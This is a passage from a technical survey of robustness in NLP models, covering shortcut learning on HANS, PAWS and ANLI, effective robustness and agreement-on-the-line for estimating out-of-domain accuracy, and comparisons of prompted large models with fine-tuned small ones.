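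The experiment's 6.4% amounts to roughly 25,000 removed items, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. The count of 727 is higher than the earlier 261, probably because the two papers matched words differently. A more precise test used paraphrases. Training BERT Base on QQP together with three other datasets had raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing the 228 QQP pairs that have complete overlap but different meanings, out of 364,000 pairs, eliminated most of this gain, lowering accuracy to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

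Pretraining alone did not help on PAWS, even though QQP contains some exceptions too. Tu and colleagues suggest that the PAWS pattern takes more examples to learn. PAWS sentences average 21 words, against 9 in HANS. When they trained models directly on each dataset, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while on PAWS the models struggled to reach 90% with almost 12,000 examples. They conclude that pretrained models do not extrapolate to patterns missing from the task data. They tested fine-tuned models with up to 355 million weights, so the conclusion may not hold for much larger ones.

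### Which tests still trouble larger models

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters and also tested them on diagnostic sets. For each set, they report the best score among the models that scored at least 85% on their original task.

Sentiment classifiers had little trouble with film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, and the best model scored about 95%. In NLI, the best models reached 97.9% on a test set made by replacing single words, but only 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on the three rounds of ANLI. On HANS, the best score was 98.9% for word overlap, but only 70.3% and 71.2% for two narrower shortcuts, which involve runs of words and clauses. The table also gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake, since the three equal parts average 80.1% at most. The best score on the PAWS pairs from QQP was 50.9%.

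Some ordinary changes of domain also remained hard. The best question-answering models scored about 67 F1 on news articles and on real Google searches. Models trained on MultiNLI did well on SNLI but struggled with NLI items about dialogue.

Better training data may help more than a larger model. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset, did not lose accuracy on any part of HANS. But its accuracy on WANLI itself was only 78.3%, which left less room for a drop.

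### Scores of recent models

Prompted models at first did poorly on these tests. Brown and colleagues (2020) found that every model smaller than the full GPT-3 scored at chance on ANLI. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored at most 39.7% on ANLI's second round and rose above chance on HANS only when its prompt included solved examples. In *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), the largest model tested, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, did much better, but no model exceeded 70% on ANLI's third round.

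The most recent scores come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who tested eight models in November 2026 without solved examples. They also deleted all the nouns from the test items and calculated how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained:

R = 100 · (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MultiNLI and had an R of 72, so it was still about 73% accurate on sentences with no nouns, many of which a person could not label.

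| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | ANLI accuracy (average of three rounds) | R on MultiNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 47 | 25 |
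| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 |

These models have thus made progress on ANLI but have not solved it. The scores probably understate what the best current systems can do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering. Grok 4.7 had the highest ANLI score, though it was tested on only 400 items per task. It also did better on ANLI than on MultiNLI, where some apparent errors may be due to disputable labels. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI mistakes by their largest model and found some ambiguity in all of them.

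HANS is still hard for very small models. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 52.3% on it in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Newer test sets, such as the one in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), combine HANS items with items that test other shortcuts, like biblical style.

To test whether current models still use shortcuts, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions to annotators, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When the nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items (R of 50 to 75, against 37 to 57). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on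 the items that avoided the cues.

The models were 93% to 98% accurate on the intact items without those cues. They can evidently make these inferences without the cues, even though they use the cues when the rest of the sentence is damaged. The items were fairly easy, and in most cases only one volunteer had checked the label.

### Do these tests exaggerate the problem?

Critics object that a model's score on a purpose-built test set is a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses on ordinary text. For HANS, a rough calculation supports them. Even if a model got all 727 of the complete-overlap exceptions in MultiNLI wrong, its accuracy on the training data would fall by less than 0.2 points. Removing BERT's reliance on the shortcut raised its MultiNLI score only from 84.1% to 84.4%.

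Selecting items that a model gets wrong exaggerates its weakness further. BERT Large agreed with the writer's label on about 70% of the hypotheses in ANLI's first round, even though people wrote them to fool it. It scores 0% on that round's test set because the set excludes those items. The selection can also reverse a ranking. After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa was about four points better than BERT on MultiNLI, but on ANLI's third round, which targeted RoBERTa, it scored 22.1% and BERT 28.8%. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found more generally that such sets lower most models' scores but disproportionately lower the score of the model used to build them. This effect matters less for the 2026 models, which nobody used to build ANLI, but it also applies to the adversarially collected sets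 in BOSS.

Old results can also mislead. For example, BERT failed almost completely on HANS, but BERT Large and RoBERTa did much better within about a year. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) criticised the continued use of BERT Base as a baseline when researchers could fine-tune better models on a single processor.

The experiment with 100 training runs best answers these objections. The models performed almost identically on MultiNLI, and only the HANS results showed that some of them used word order and others hardly did. A larger sample of the same kind of text would not have helped much, because the items that separate the models are so rare in it. Such items may be common elsewhere. For instance, a program that checks summaries against their sources will often process false sentences made up almost entirely of words from the source.

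To use a diagnostic score to estimate lost accuracy, a developer also needs to know how often the pattern occurs in the text the model will process. If 2% of the items contain the pattern and the model gets 80% of those wrong, these errors lower its overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

Contrast sets stay closer to ordinary text. Experts make small edits to real test items, usually changing the correct answer, and a model passes only if it gets the original and all the edited versions right. Gupta and colleagues tested the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 this way, after it had been trained on nearly all of the tasks. On every task, it answered the original items correctly much more often than it got both the original and all its edited versions right.

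## Whether in-domain accuracy predicts out-of-domain accuracy

In the experiment with 100 training runs of BERT, models with almost the same accuracy on MultiNLI had very different accuracy on HANS, so MultiNLI accuracy did not predict HANS accuracy. In-domain accuracy often does predict out-of-domain accuracy when the text is more ordinary than the diagnostic examples in HANS. This matters to a company that has labelled film reviews but no labelled tweets, because it can compare classifiers only on reviews and has to hope that the best one will also be best on tweets. To find out when in-domain accuracy is a good predictor, researchers test many models on both kinds of text and plot one score against the other.

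### The trend on SQuAD

Miller and colleagues made such plots for about 100 SQuAD models, which they ran on four new test sets built by repeating SQuAD's collection procedure on other text. In each plot, the points lay close to a straight line. The slope was 0.92 for the new Wikipedia questions, 1.02 for the New York Times, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.89, in the same order.

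A slope of 1.36 means that a model scoring one F1 point higher than another on SQuAD scores, on average, 1.36 points higher on the Amazon questions. The drop in F1 from SQuAD to the Amazon questions therefore shrinks as models get better.

| Model | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Source drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | 18.7 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
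| BERT Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

A slope above 1 means that F1 rose more on Amazon than on SQuAD, but the relative reduction in error can still be smaller on Amazon. Counting the distance from a perfect F1 as error, BERT Large has 68% less error than BiDAF on SQuAD but only 56% less on Amazon. It gains more points on Amazon because BiDAF's F1 was lower there.

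The linear trend between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy predicts differences between models well when they are ten points apart, but poorly when they are close. XLNet and XLNet-123 differ by only 0.2 points on SQuAD, and the one that scores lower there scores 4.0 points higher on Amazon. People score the same as XLNet on SQuAD but 10.4 points higher on Amazon, which puts them far above the trend line. The trend therefore describes this group of models and is not a limit set by the questions.

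### Effective robustness

If out-of-domain scores rise with in-domain scores, a model that does better on new text may just be better in general. To account for this, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a 2020 study, proposed effective robustness, the part of a model's out-of-domain accuracy that its in-domain accuracy does not predict.

The calculation starts with a group of baseline models. Researchers measure each one's in-domain accuracy x and OOD accuracy y, as numbers between 0 and 1, and convert both to the logit scale:

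logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Converting accuracies to logits stretches differences near 0 and 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the errors and adds 0.70 to the logit, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.04. When out-of-domain accuracy is plotted against in-domain accuracy, the points usually lie closer to a straight line after such a conversion. Miller and colleagues used a similar conversion, the probit, which raised R² for the Amazon questions from 0.89 to 0.94.

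Next, the researchers fit a line through the converted scores of the baseline models, logit(y) = w · logit(x) + b. To predict any other model's OOD accuracy, they put its in-domain accuracy into this equation and convert the result back to an ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is the model's actual OOD accuracy minus this prediction.

In an invented example, the line relating accuracy on film reviews (x) to accuracy on tweets (y) is logit(y) = 0.8 · logit(x) − 0.4. A classifier has an accuracy of 0.80 on film reviews. The logit of 0.80 is 1.39, so the predicted logit for tweets is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.4 = 0.71, or an accuracy of about 0.67. If the classifier's actual accuracy on tweets is 0.74, its effective robustness is 0.74 − 0.67 = 0.07.

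Suppose a second classifier scores 0.90 on reviews and 0.78 on tweets. The line predicts about 0.80 on tweets, so the classifier's effective robustness is about −0.02. The company should still choose it over the first, because it labels more tweets correctly. Effective robustness is useful for identifying methods that change the relationship between the two scores, but it is a poor criterion for choosing a model.

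Among accurate image classifiers, the main ones that did better out of domain than their in-domain accuracy predicted (positive effective robustness) had trained on much more data than the standard set, though more data did not always help. Extra training data also had mixed results for question-answering models. On Reddit and Amazon, Delphi, the MRQA entry, scored well above what its in-domain performance predicted, while many others scored close to the prediction.

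### More than 350 question-answering models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, by Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), is the largest study of this kind on text. They tested over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion weights, on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including the four test sets by Miller and colleagues and eleven datasets from the MRQA collection. All the models except the zero-shot ones used SQuAD's training data, so SQuAD was the in-domain reference.

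The baseline trend came from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model gets a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends. Awadalla and colleagues compared it with several alternatives:

- In prompt fine-tuning, the model keeps its original output layer and learns to write the answer as text.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes only a small number of weights, some of them in small added modules.
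- RXF and FreeLB disturb the model's inputs during training to make it more robust.
- Few-shot fine-tuning uses between 16 and 1,024 training questions.
- In-context models get one or four solved SQuAD questions in the prompt, and zero-shot models get none.

Almost every model scored lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Among models with the new output layer, BERT-style models, GPT-style models, and models that combine the two designs all followed the same trend, although differences in their pretraining data could have hidden an effect of design. Larger fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2 were not consistently more robust, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for question answering.

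Parameter-efficient methods were as robust as changing all the weights, although freezing most of a model might be expected to preserve more of its general ability. RXF and FreeLB also stayed on the trend. Six runs of RoBERTa Large with different random starts had nearly the same effective robustness, so random variation between runs, which matters a lot on HANS, seems minor when scores are averaged over 15 datasets.

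The exceptions were models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD. Zero-shot and in-context models were well above the trend, so they had higher OOD scores than fine-tuned models would have at the same SQuAD score. Models prompt fine-tuned on few examples were also above the trend, especially GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, the two largest tested this way. But effective robustness fell when Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of training questions for GPT models from 16 to 1,024.

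Effective robustness can fall even when a model's answers on new text improve. Further training raised the SQuAD score and with it the predicted OOD score, so effective robustness would fall if the actual OOD score rose, but by less than predicted.

Comparing the highest-scoring models is more useful for choosing one. The best model fine-tuned on SQuAD scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. These models also differed in size and pretraining, so the result does not show what prompting alone contributes.

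Results varied across the datasets included in the average. On the new Wikipedia questions, every model did about as well as on SQuAD, so no method could be much more robust than another. On SearchQA, which has quiz questions with passages from web searches, most zero-shot and in-context models lost their advantage, and only the larger ones, GPT-J and the 175-billion-weight OPT, kept it. Higher SQuAD scores also came with smaller gains on SearchQA than on other datasets. On DROP, which has questions about quantities, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD, then quickly.

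### Is SQuAD a fair reference for every model?

A model fine-tuned on SQuAD has trained on questions similar to SQuAD's test questions. A zero-shot model has not, so SQuAD is no more in-domain for it than the other datasets are. It may lose points on SQuAD for not knowing the dataset's conventions, such as how much detail an answer should include. A lower SQuAD score lowers the accuracy predicted for the other datasets, which raises the model's effective robustness. An in-context model has seen a few SQuAD questions, but far fewer than the tens of thousands used for fine-tuning.

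*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of in-domain reference set can change which image classifiers look more robust. It compared models trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from YFCC. The OOD test was the new version of ImageNet that Recht and colleagues collected. The YFCC models looked more robust when the in-domain reference was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was made from YFCC.

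Their solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both reference sets at once:

logit(y) = w₁ · logit(x₁) + w₂ · logit(x₂) + b

Here, x₁ is accuracy on the first reference set and x₂ is accuracy on the second. Average effective robustness fell from 2.6 points to 0.8 for the YFCC models, and from 6.0 points to zero for models trained on LAION, another captioned collection. The predictions also became more accurate. On a test set of sketches, R² for the comparison with LAION rose from 0.28 to 0.94.

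Some models that combine a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning kept their advantage, averaging 4.7 points above the prediction. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because the training distribution of such a model is unclear.

The study shows that scoring above a trend based on SQuAD is, by itself, weak evidence that prompted models have an advantage in question answering. It does not show that the advantage is an artefact, because it left text to future work and its method requires knowing what each model was trained on, which is often impossible for large language models. The tie between the best fine-tuned and best in-context models is more reliable, because it rests on a direct comparison of OOD scores and needs no reference set.

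Pretraining data could also change the trend for language models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared models' losses, a measure of prediction error, across pretraining datasets and later tasks. The pretraining data determined how the losses were related, while model size, tokenizer and even architecture had little effect.

Fine-tuned models appear less sensitive to differences in pretraining data. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that GPT, OPT and Llama models fine-tuned on the same task all followed the same line relating in-domain to out-of-domain accuracy, despite these differences. The researchers suspect that the pretraining datasets were too similar to produce separate lines.

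### Trends that bend or reverse

Yuan and colleagues found three patterns in how in-domain and out-of-domain scores change together, and not all of them are straight lines. They used BOSS, their benchmark of deliberately difficult shifts, and varied model size, training length, the number of training examples and the number of trainable weights.

In the BOSS results for sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and most of the tests on toxic comments, OOD scores rose linearly with in-domain scores. But the slope was below 1, so the gap widened as models improved, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues found on Reddit and Amazon. The two studies cover different ranges of in-domain scores. The SQuAD leaderboard consists of finished systems, while many of the BOSS models had barely started to learn the task, with in-domain scores close to zero in some plots.

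In extractive question answering, scores on AdversarialQA rose slowly with SQuAD scores at first, then much faster once SQuAD scores passed a certain point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work only on SQuAD, and later learn more of the task itself. Awadalla and colleagues found a similar pattern on DROP in their larger study. A developer who extrapolated from weak models would underestimate the scores of strong ones on such datasets.

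The third pattern, a V shape, occurred mainly in NLI. As accuracy on MultiNLI rose, accuracy on ANLI first fell and then recovered. The proposed explanation is that a model of medium ability gets better at detecting word overlap, which lowers its ANLI accuracy, while a stronger model can ignore overlap and do the actual task. However, these ANLI scores range only from about 28% to 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. ANLI's test items are also ones that earlier models got wrong, so a model may score below chance because it resembles those models.

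Accuracy on AdvCivil, the set of altered toxic comments, fitted none of these patterns because it fell steadily as accuracy on unaltered comments rose. Yuan and colleagues again suspect that the models relied increasingly on shortcuts, which the alterations remove.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) links such reversals to the severity of the shift. It notes that NLI tests that target shortcuts can produce a negative relationship between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, while milder shifts in question answering produce a positive one. This fits most of these results, but severity is hard to judge before testing.

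The trend can also break down on ordinary datasets without reversing. In GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues found a linear relationship between models' overall in-domain and OOD scores. For single tasks, the relationship was strong for sentence similarity and for judging whether a sentence answers a question. It was extremely weak for both paraphrase datasets, so the overall trend is a poor guide to how well a paraphrase detector will generalize.

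### Does success on one new dataset predict success on another?

Effective robustness is easiest to interpret if models that exceed their predicted accuracy on one new dataset tend to do so on others. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in NLI. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on small samples of SNLI or MultiNLI. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on the in-domain dataset and seven others.

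Scores on two new datasets will often rise together just because the model is learning the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve f for each new dataset d that predicts the OOD score from the in-domain score at the same moment t. They then calculated how far the actual score was from the prediction:

residual(t, d) = OOD score(t, d) − f(in-domain score at t)

The partial correlation of two datasets is the correlation between their residuals. For example, it is positive for HANS and ANLI if the model tends to do better than predicted on ANLI at the points in training where it does better than predicted on HANS. It is around zero if the two datasets have nothing in common beyond general progress on the task.

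The partial correlations between datasets showed no overall pattern. The same two datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. The correlations did not become consistently stronger with model size, and training on SNLI rather than MultiNLI made no clear difference.

The final scores show that a single test can be misleading. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs of the largest model in each family, fine-tuned on 128 SNLI examples. Random guessing scores 50% on every dataset in this version.

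| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MultiNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (school science) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B generalizes well to MultiNLI but does no better than guessing on PAWS, where sentence pairs share most of their words. OPT appears much more robust than OLMo 2 when the models are tested only on SciTail, but much less robust when they are tested only on PAWS.

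The partial correlations are less convincing than these scores. The OPT models trained on SNLI averaged between 48.6% and 53.0% on three of the seven new datasets, so their residuals there may be mostly noise, which would not correlate consistently with anything. The training samples were also very small, and the study covers only NLI. Its results are compatible with the trends in question answering because the partial correlations remove the effect of in-domain accuracy. They still suggest that a model's effective robustness on one dataset is a poor predictor of its effective robustness on another.

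### Estimating accuracy without labels

The company cannot plot a trend for tweets because it would need labelled tweets to measure out-of-domain accuracy. But it can measure how often two classifiers give the same answer, which requires no labels. In some cases, agreement between models follows the same line as accuracy, a pattern called agreement-on-the-line.

To use it, the company would fine-tune several classifiers on its film reviews and measure how often each pair agrees, first on held-out reviews and then on unlabelled tweets. It would convert these rates to the probit scale, which uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and fit a line:

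Φ⁻¹(agreement on tweets) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on reviews) + b

If the pattern holds, accuracy follows a line with the same a and b, so the company can put each classifier's accuracy on reviews into the equation to estimate its accuracy on tweets. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is −0.2. A classifier that gets 90% of reviews right would get about 80% of tweets right.

This works only if the classifiers make different enough mistakes. Classifiers fine-tuned briefly from one pretrained model may make the same mistakes on new text, so their agreement stays high while their accuracy falls. The 2024 study of agreement tried three ways to make them differ: a new random output layer for each, a different order of the training data, or a different subset of it. For GPT-2 and OPT models, a random output layer worked best. The average error in estimating F1 on the Reddit questions was 3.5% of the true score with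 random output layers, 9.6% with different orders and 13.9% with different subsets. For models that write out their answers instead of marking a span, all three methods worked.

Combining models from several families also gave good estimates. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 5% on a true score of 80 is 4 points. The last column is for ATC, a method based on the models' confidence.

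| Test set | Line fitted to agreement | Agreement used directly | Confidence (ATC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia questions | 6.3 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| New York Times questions | 1.6 | 23.5 | 4.0 |
| Reddit questions | 3.6 | 26.6 | 19.1 |
| Amazon questions | 3.6 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| SNLI, after training on MultiNLI | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.3 |

The agreement line was most useful where performance dropped most, on Reddit and Amazon. On SNLI, the raw agreement rate was just as good.

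Failures of the method can also be partly anticipated, because if the agreement rates do not lie close to a line, accuracy probably does not either. The researchers excluded such cases, all of them image datasets, from their main comparison, and on several of them the estimates were off by more than half of the true score. For language models, the main limitation concerns prompting. The relationship was weak when the researchers prompted versions of OLMo 7B from different stages of pretraining without fine-tuning them, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* concludes that the method is unreliable for models used this way.

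The accuracy of prompted models is hard to predict even within one domain. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had models such as GPT-4o-mini predict different columns of the same dataset. Good results on some columns were only weak evidence of good results on others, so a model that detects complaints in tweets may not detect sarcasm in them.

Agreement between prompted models can still be a useful first check. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models, including DeepSeek-V4, inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Ranking the settings by agreement gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (rank correlation 0.98). Agreement can therefore help researchers decide where the method is feasible, but the evidence comes from only eight settings of one task,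 and researchers can't calculate accuracy from the agreement rate alone.

Models may increasingly agree for reasons other than being right. According to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), agreement between two models, on a scale that subtracts a baseline, rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026. The best model's agreement with human readers was 0.047, about the same as readers' agreement with one another (0.040). This task is an extreme case because readers disagree a great deal, but shared errors would make raw agreement overestimate accuracy on any task.

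*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still describes estimating accuracy on unlabelled OOD data as highly challenging. It criticises existing methods for relying only on the model under test, whose predictions may be biased on new text, and adds a second, more general model for guidance. For a company that can afford to label a few hundred tweets, measuring accuracy directly is simpler. With 400 random tweets and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and the estimate does not depend on any trend.

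## Large prompted models against small fine-tuned models

The company with labelled film reviews and unlabelled tweets can fine-tune a small model on the reviews, or it can ask a large model to label the tweets directly, with or without some labelled reviews in the prompt. Comparisons show which option works better but not why, because the models also differ in size and pretraining. In the most recent studies, the large model usually does better if the only labels come from another domain. A small model fine-tuned on labels from the target domain matches the large model on some tasks and easily beats it on others.

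### Emotions in social media posts

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) uses ten datasets of tweets, Reddit and Facebook posts, and online comments in five languages. Models label each text as joy, sadness, anger or fear and are scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four emotions, here multiplied by 100.

The small model was tabularisai, a multilingual BERT-style transformer already trained on synthetic text to recognise emotions. Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on each of ten datasets and tested every version on all ten. They gave the large model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, only a question and a short description of each emotion. The table shows the average and the results for five of the datasets.

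| Test set | GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | Small model fine-tuned on the same dataset | Small model fine-tuned on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 70.6 | 71.7 | 55.3 |
| BRIGHTER (German Reddit posts) | 85.4 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| EMit (Italian tweets) | 82.1 | 80.9 | 61.1 |
| SemEval-2018 (Spanish tweets) | 83.8 | 81.6 | 61.0 |
| Universal Joy (French Facebook posts) | 52.9 | 58.3 | 41.7 |
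| GoEmotions (English Reddit posts) | 56.3 | 77.8 | 51.7 |

On average, the small model scored about a point higher than GPT-6 Luna when its training data came from the same dataset as the test texts, and 15 points lower when it came from one of the other datasets. The last two columns use the same test texts, so the difference of about 16 points between them is an average target drop and can't be due to harder tests.

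The first two columns are nearly tied overall, but individual datasets show large differences in both directions. GPT-6 Luna was 14 points ahead on BRIGHTER and 21 behind on GoEmotions, which has almost 25,000 training texts, nearly six times as many as any other dataset. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that the result on a new dataset could plausibly range from a 24-point win for the fine-tuned model to a 21-point win for GPT-6 Luna. A company that has labels should therefore test both.

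The large model's advantage over a classifier trained on a different dataset also depends on the classifier. XLM-EMO, a similar transformer that had already trained on real emotion datasets in 19 languages, averaged 59.6 after fine-tuning on a different dataset, against 68.0 for GPT-6 Luna on the same eight test sets. GPT-6 Luna was significantly better on only two of the eight and significantly worse on GoEmotions. XLM-EMO averaged 61.6 without further fine-tuning, so training it on one more dataset from another domain slightly lowered its average.

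Prompting alone doesn't produce these results. Qwen3.5-2B, a general 2-billion-parameter model, averaged only 57.1 with the same instructions. Its scores had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across changes in question wording and option order, compared with 1.3 for GPT-6 Luna. But a model of the same size and origin, trained specifically to choose among listed options, reached 66.9. Suitable training can evidently make up for much of the difference in size.

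GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so its results may understate what it can do. But all ten datasets are public and its training data are unknown, so it may have seen some of the test items.

### Tasks where the labels carry more information

Fine-tuned models do best where the correct answer depends on rules that a short instruction doesn't convey. Named entity recognition is a clear case, because annotators must decide which things count as entities and where each one starts and ends. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports F1 scores of about 0.84 for two fine-tuned BERT models, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, scored 0.27 without examples in its prompt. *NER-D* (Brinner, Cimiano and colleagues, 2026) collects 13 German datasets from nine domains, including law, medicine and archaeology. With prompting alone,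 GPT-5.4 mini beat the smaller open models on 6 of the 13 datasets. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the smaller models did substantially better than GPT-5.4 mini.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) shows the same division. Most large models, prompted without any examples, matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-style model on sentiment. The fine-tuned models beat most of the large ones on genre and topic, where the labels follow specific guidelines.

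A more capable model isn't always better at guessing such guidelines. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested how well models classify Reddit users' responses to misinformation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.50, the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.42, and fine-tuned transformers did better than both.

These results come from models trained and tested on the same kind of data, so they show the value of in-domain labels rather than robustness to a new domain. Without such labels, the large models usually perform better again. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) fine-tuned small models on Italian medical tasks and tested them on six datasets they had not trained on. Fine-tuning still improved their results, though much less than on familiar data, and they scored below Qwen3-32B prompted with four solved examples. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies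 models that grade other models' answers, likewise recommends using a large model without examples over fine-tuning on data from another domain.

When accuracy is similar, the main argument for the small model is its lower cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned BERT-style models were at least as accurate as prompted ones on familiar data and 10 to 100 times cheaper to run. But prompting may still be affordable. Piccolo and colleagues calculated that GPT-6 Luna costs roughly two cents per thousand texts, and at that rate the company could label a million tweets for about $20.

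### The BOSS results

Much of the belief that prompting is more robust comes from studies of models from 2022 and 2023. Yuan and colleagues compared small fine-tuned models with several prompted ones on BOSS, their benchmark of distribution shifts chosen to be difficult. The table shows some of the scores for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, whose prompt contained solved examples from the same dataset the small model was trained on.

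| Test set | Fine-tuned small model | gpt-3.5-turbo with examples |
|---|---|---|
| *In domain* | | |
| Amazon reviews (sentiment) | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| SQuAD (question answering) | 93.1 | 82.8 |
| Few-NERD (named entities) | 79.9 | 40.2 |
| *Out of domain* | | |
| DynaSent (sentiment) | 47.4 | 77.2 |
| SemEval tweets (sentiment) | 49.9 | 65.3 |
| ANLI (NLI) | 36.2 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA (question answering) | 37.5 | 64.1 |
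| WANLI (NLI) | 63.3 | 49.5 |
| CoNLL (named entities) | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| NewsQA (question answering) | 63.8 | 50.4 |

The small models did better on all five in-domain datasets. Yuan and colleagues concluded that large models did better on most out-of-domain datasets, and they still recommended in-context learning for these in the abstract of the later NeurIPS version. Their scores only partly support this. With examples in the prompt, gpt-3.5-turbo beat the small models on 7 of the 15 out-of-domain datasets, and text-davinci-003, a related OpenAI model, beat them on 9. The wins were larger than the losses, so the averages favour prompting more clearly: 53.5 for the small models, 58.2 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 60.9 for text-davinci-003.

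The choice of test sets favours the prompted models, because Yuan and colleagues chose the sets partly for being hard for a fine-tuned model. Four of the sets (DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdversarialQA) also contain items meant to make existing models fail, and a very different model may not share those weaknesses.

On those four datasets, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 18 points higher than the small models on average. On the other eleven, they scored about the same, at 56.0 and 56.1, so its whole advantage comes from the four adversarial sets. Without those sets, text-davinci-003's lead shrinks from 7 points to 4. The remaining eleven are not a neutral sample either, because Yuan and colleagues left out easy datasets like IMDb.

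Contamination may also have raised the prompted models' scores. Most of the test sets were already public when OpenAI trained these models, and Yuan and colleagues concede that only text published after a model's training cutoff is certain to be new to it.

Model size explains only some of the differences. The fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters closed most of the gap to gpt-3.5-turbo on ANLI, but on DynaSent it reached only 51.1, 26 points behind. LLaMA-7B, a weaker prompted model, also did poorly, scoring close to zero on all the named entity datasets and about 33% on ANLI, which is chance level.

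### GLUE-X and the comparison across seven tasks

GLUE-X is a useful check because its test sets were not selected to be hard for fine-tuned models. Yang and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo one solved example per label and tested them on 1,000 items for each of the eight tasks. Out of domain, the two models averaged 65.0 and 66.9, while the best fine-tuned model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 74.6. gpt-3.5-turbo beat ELECTRA-large only on sentiment, by less than a point.

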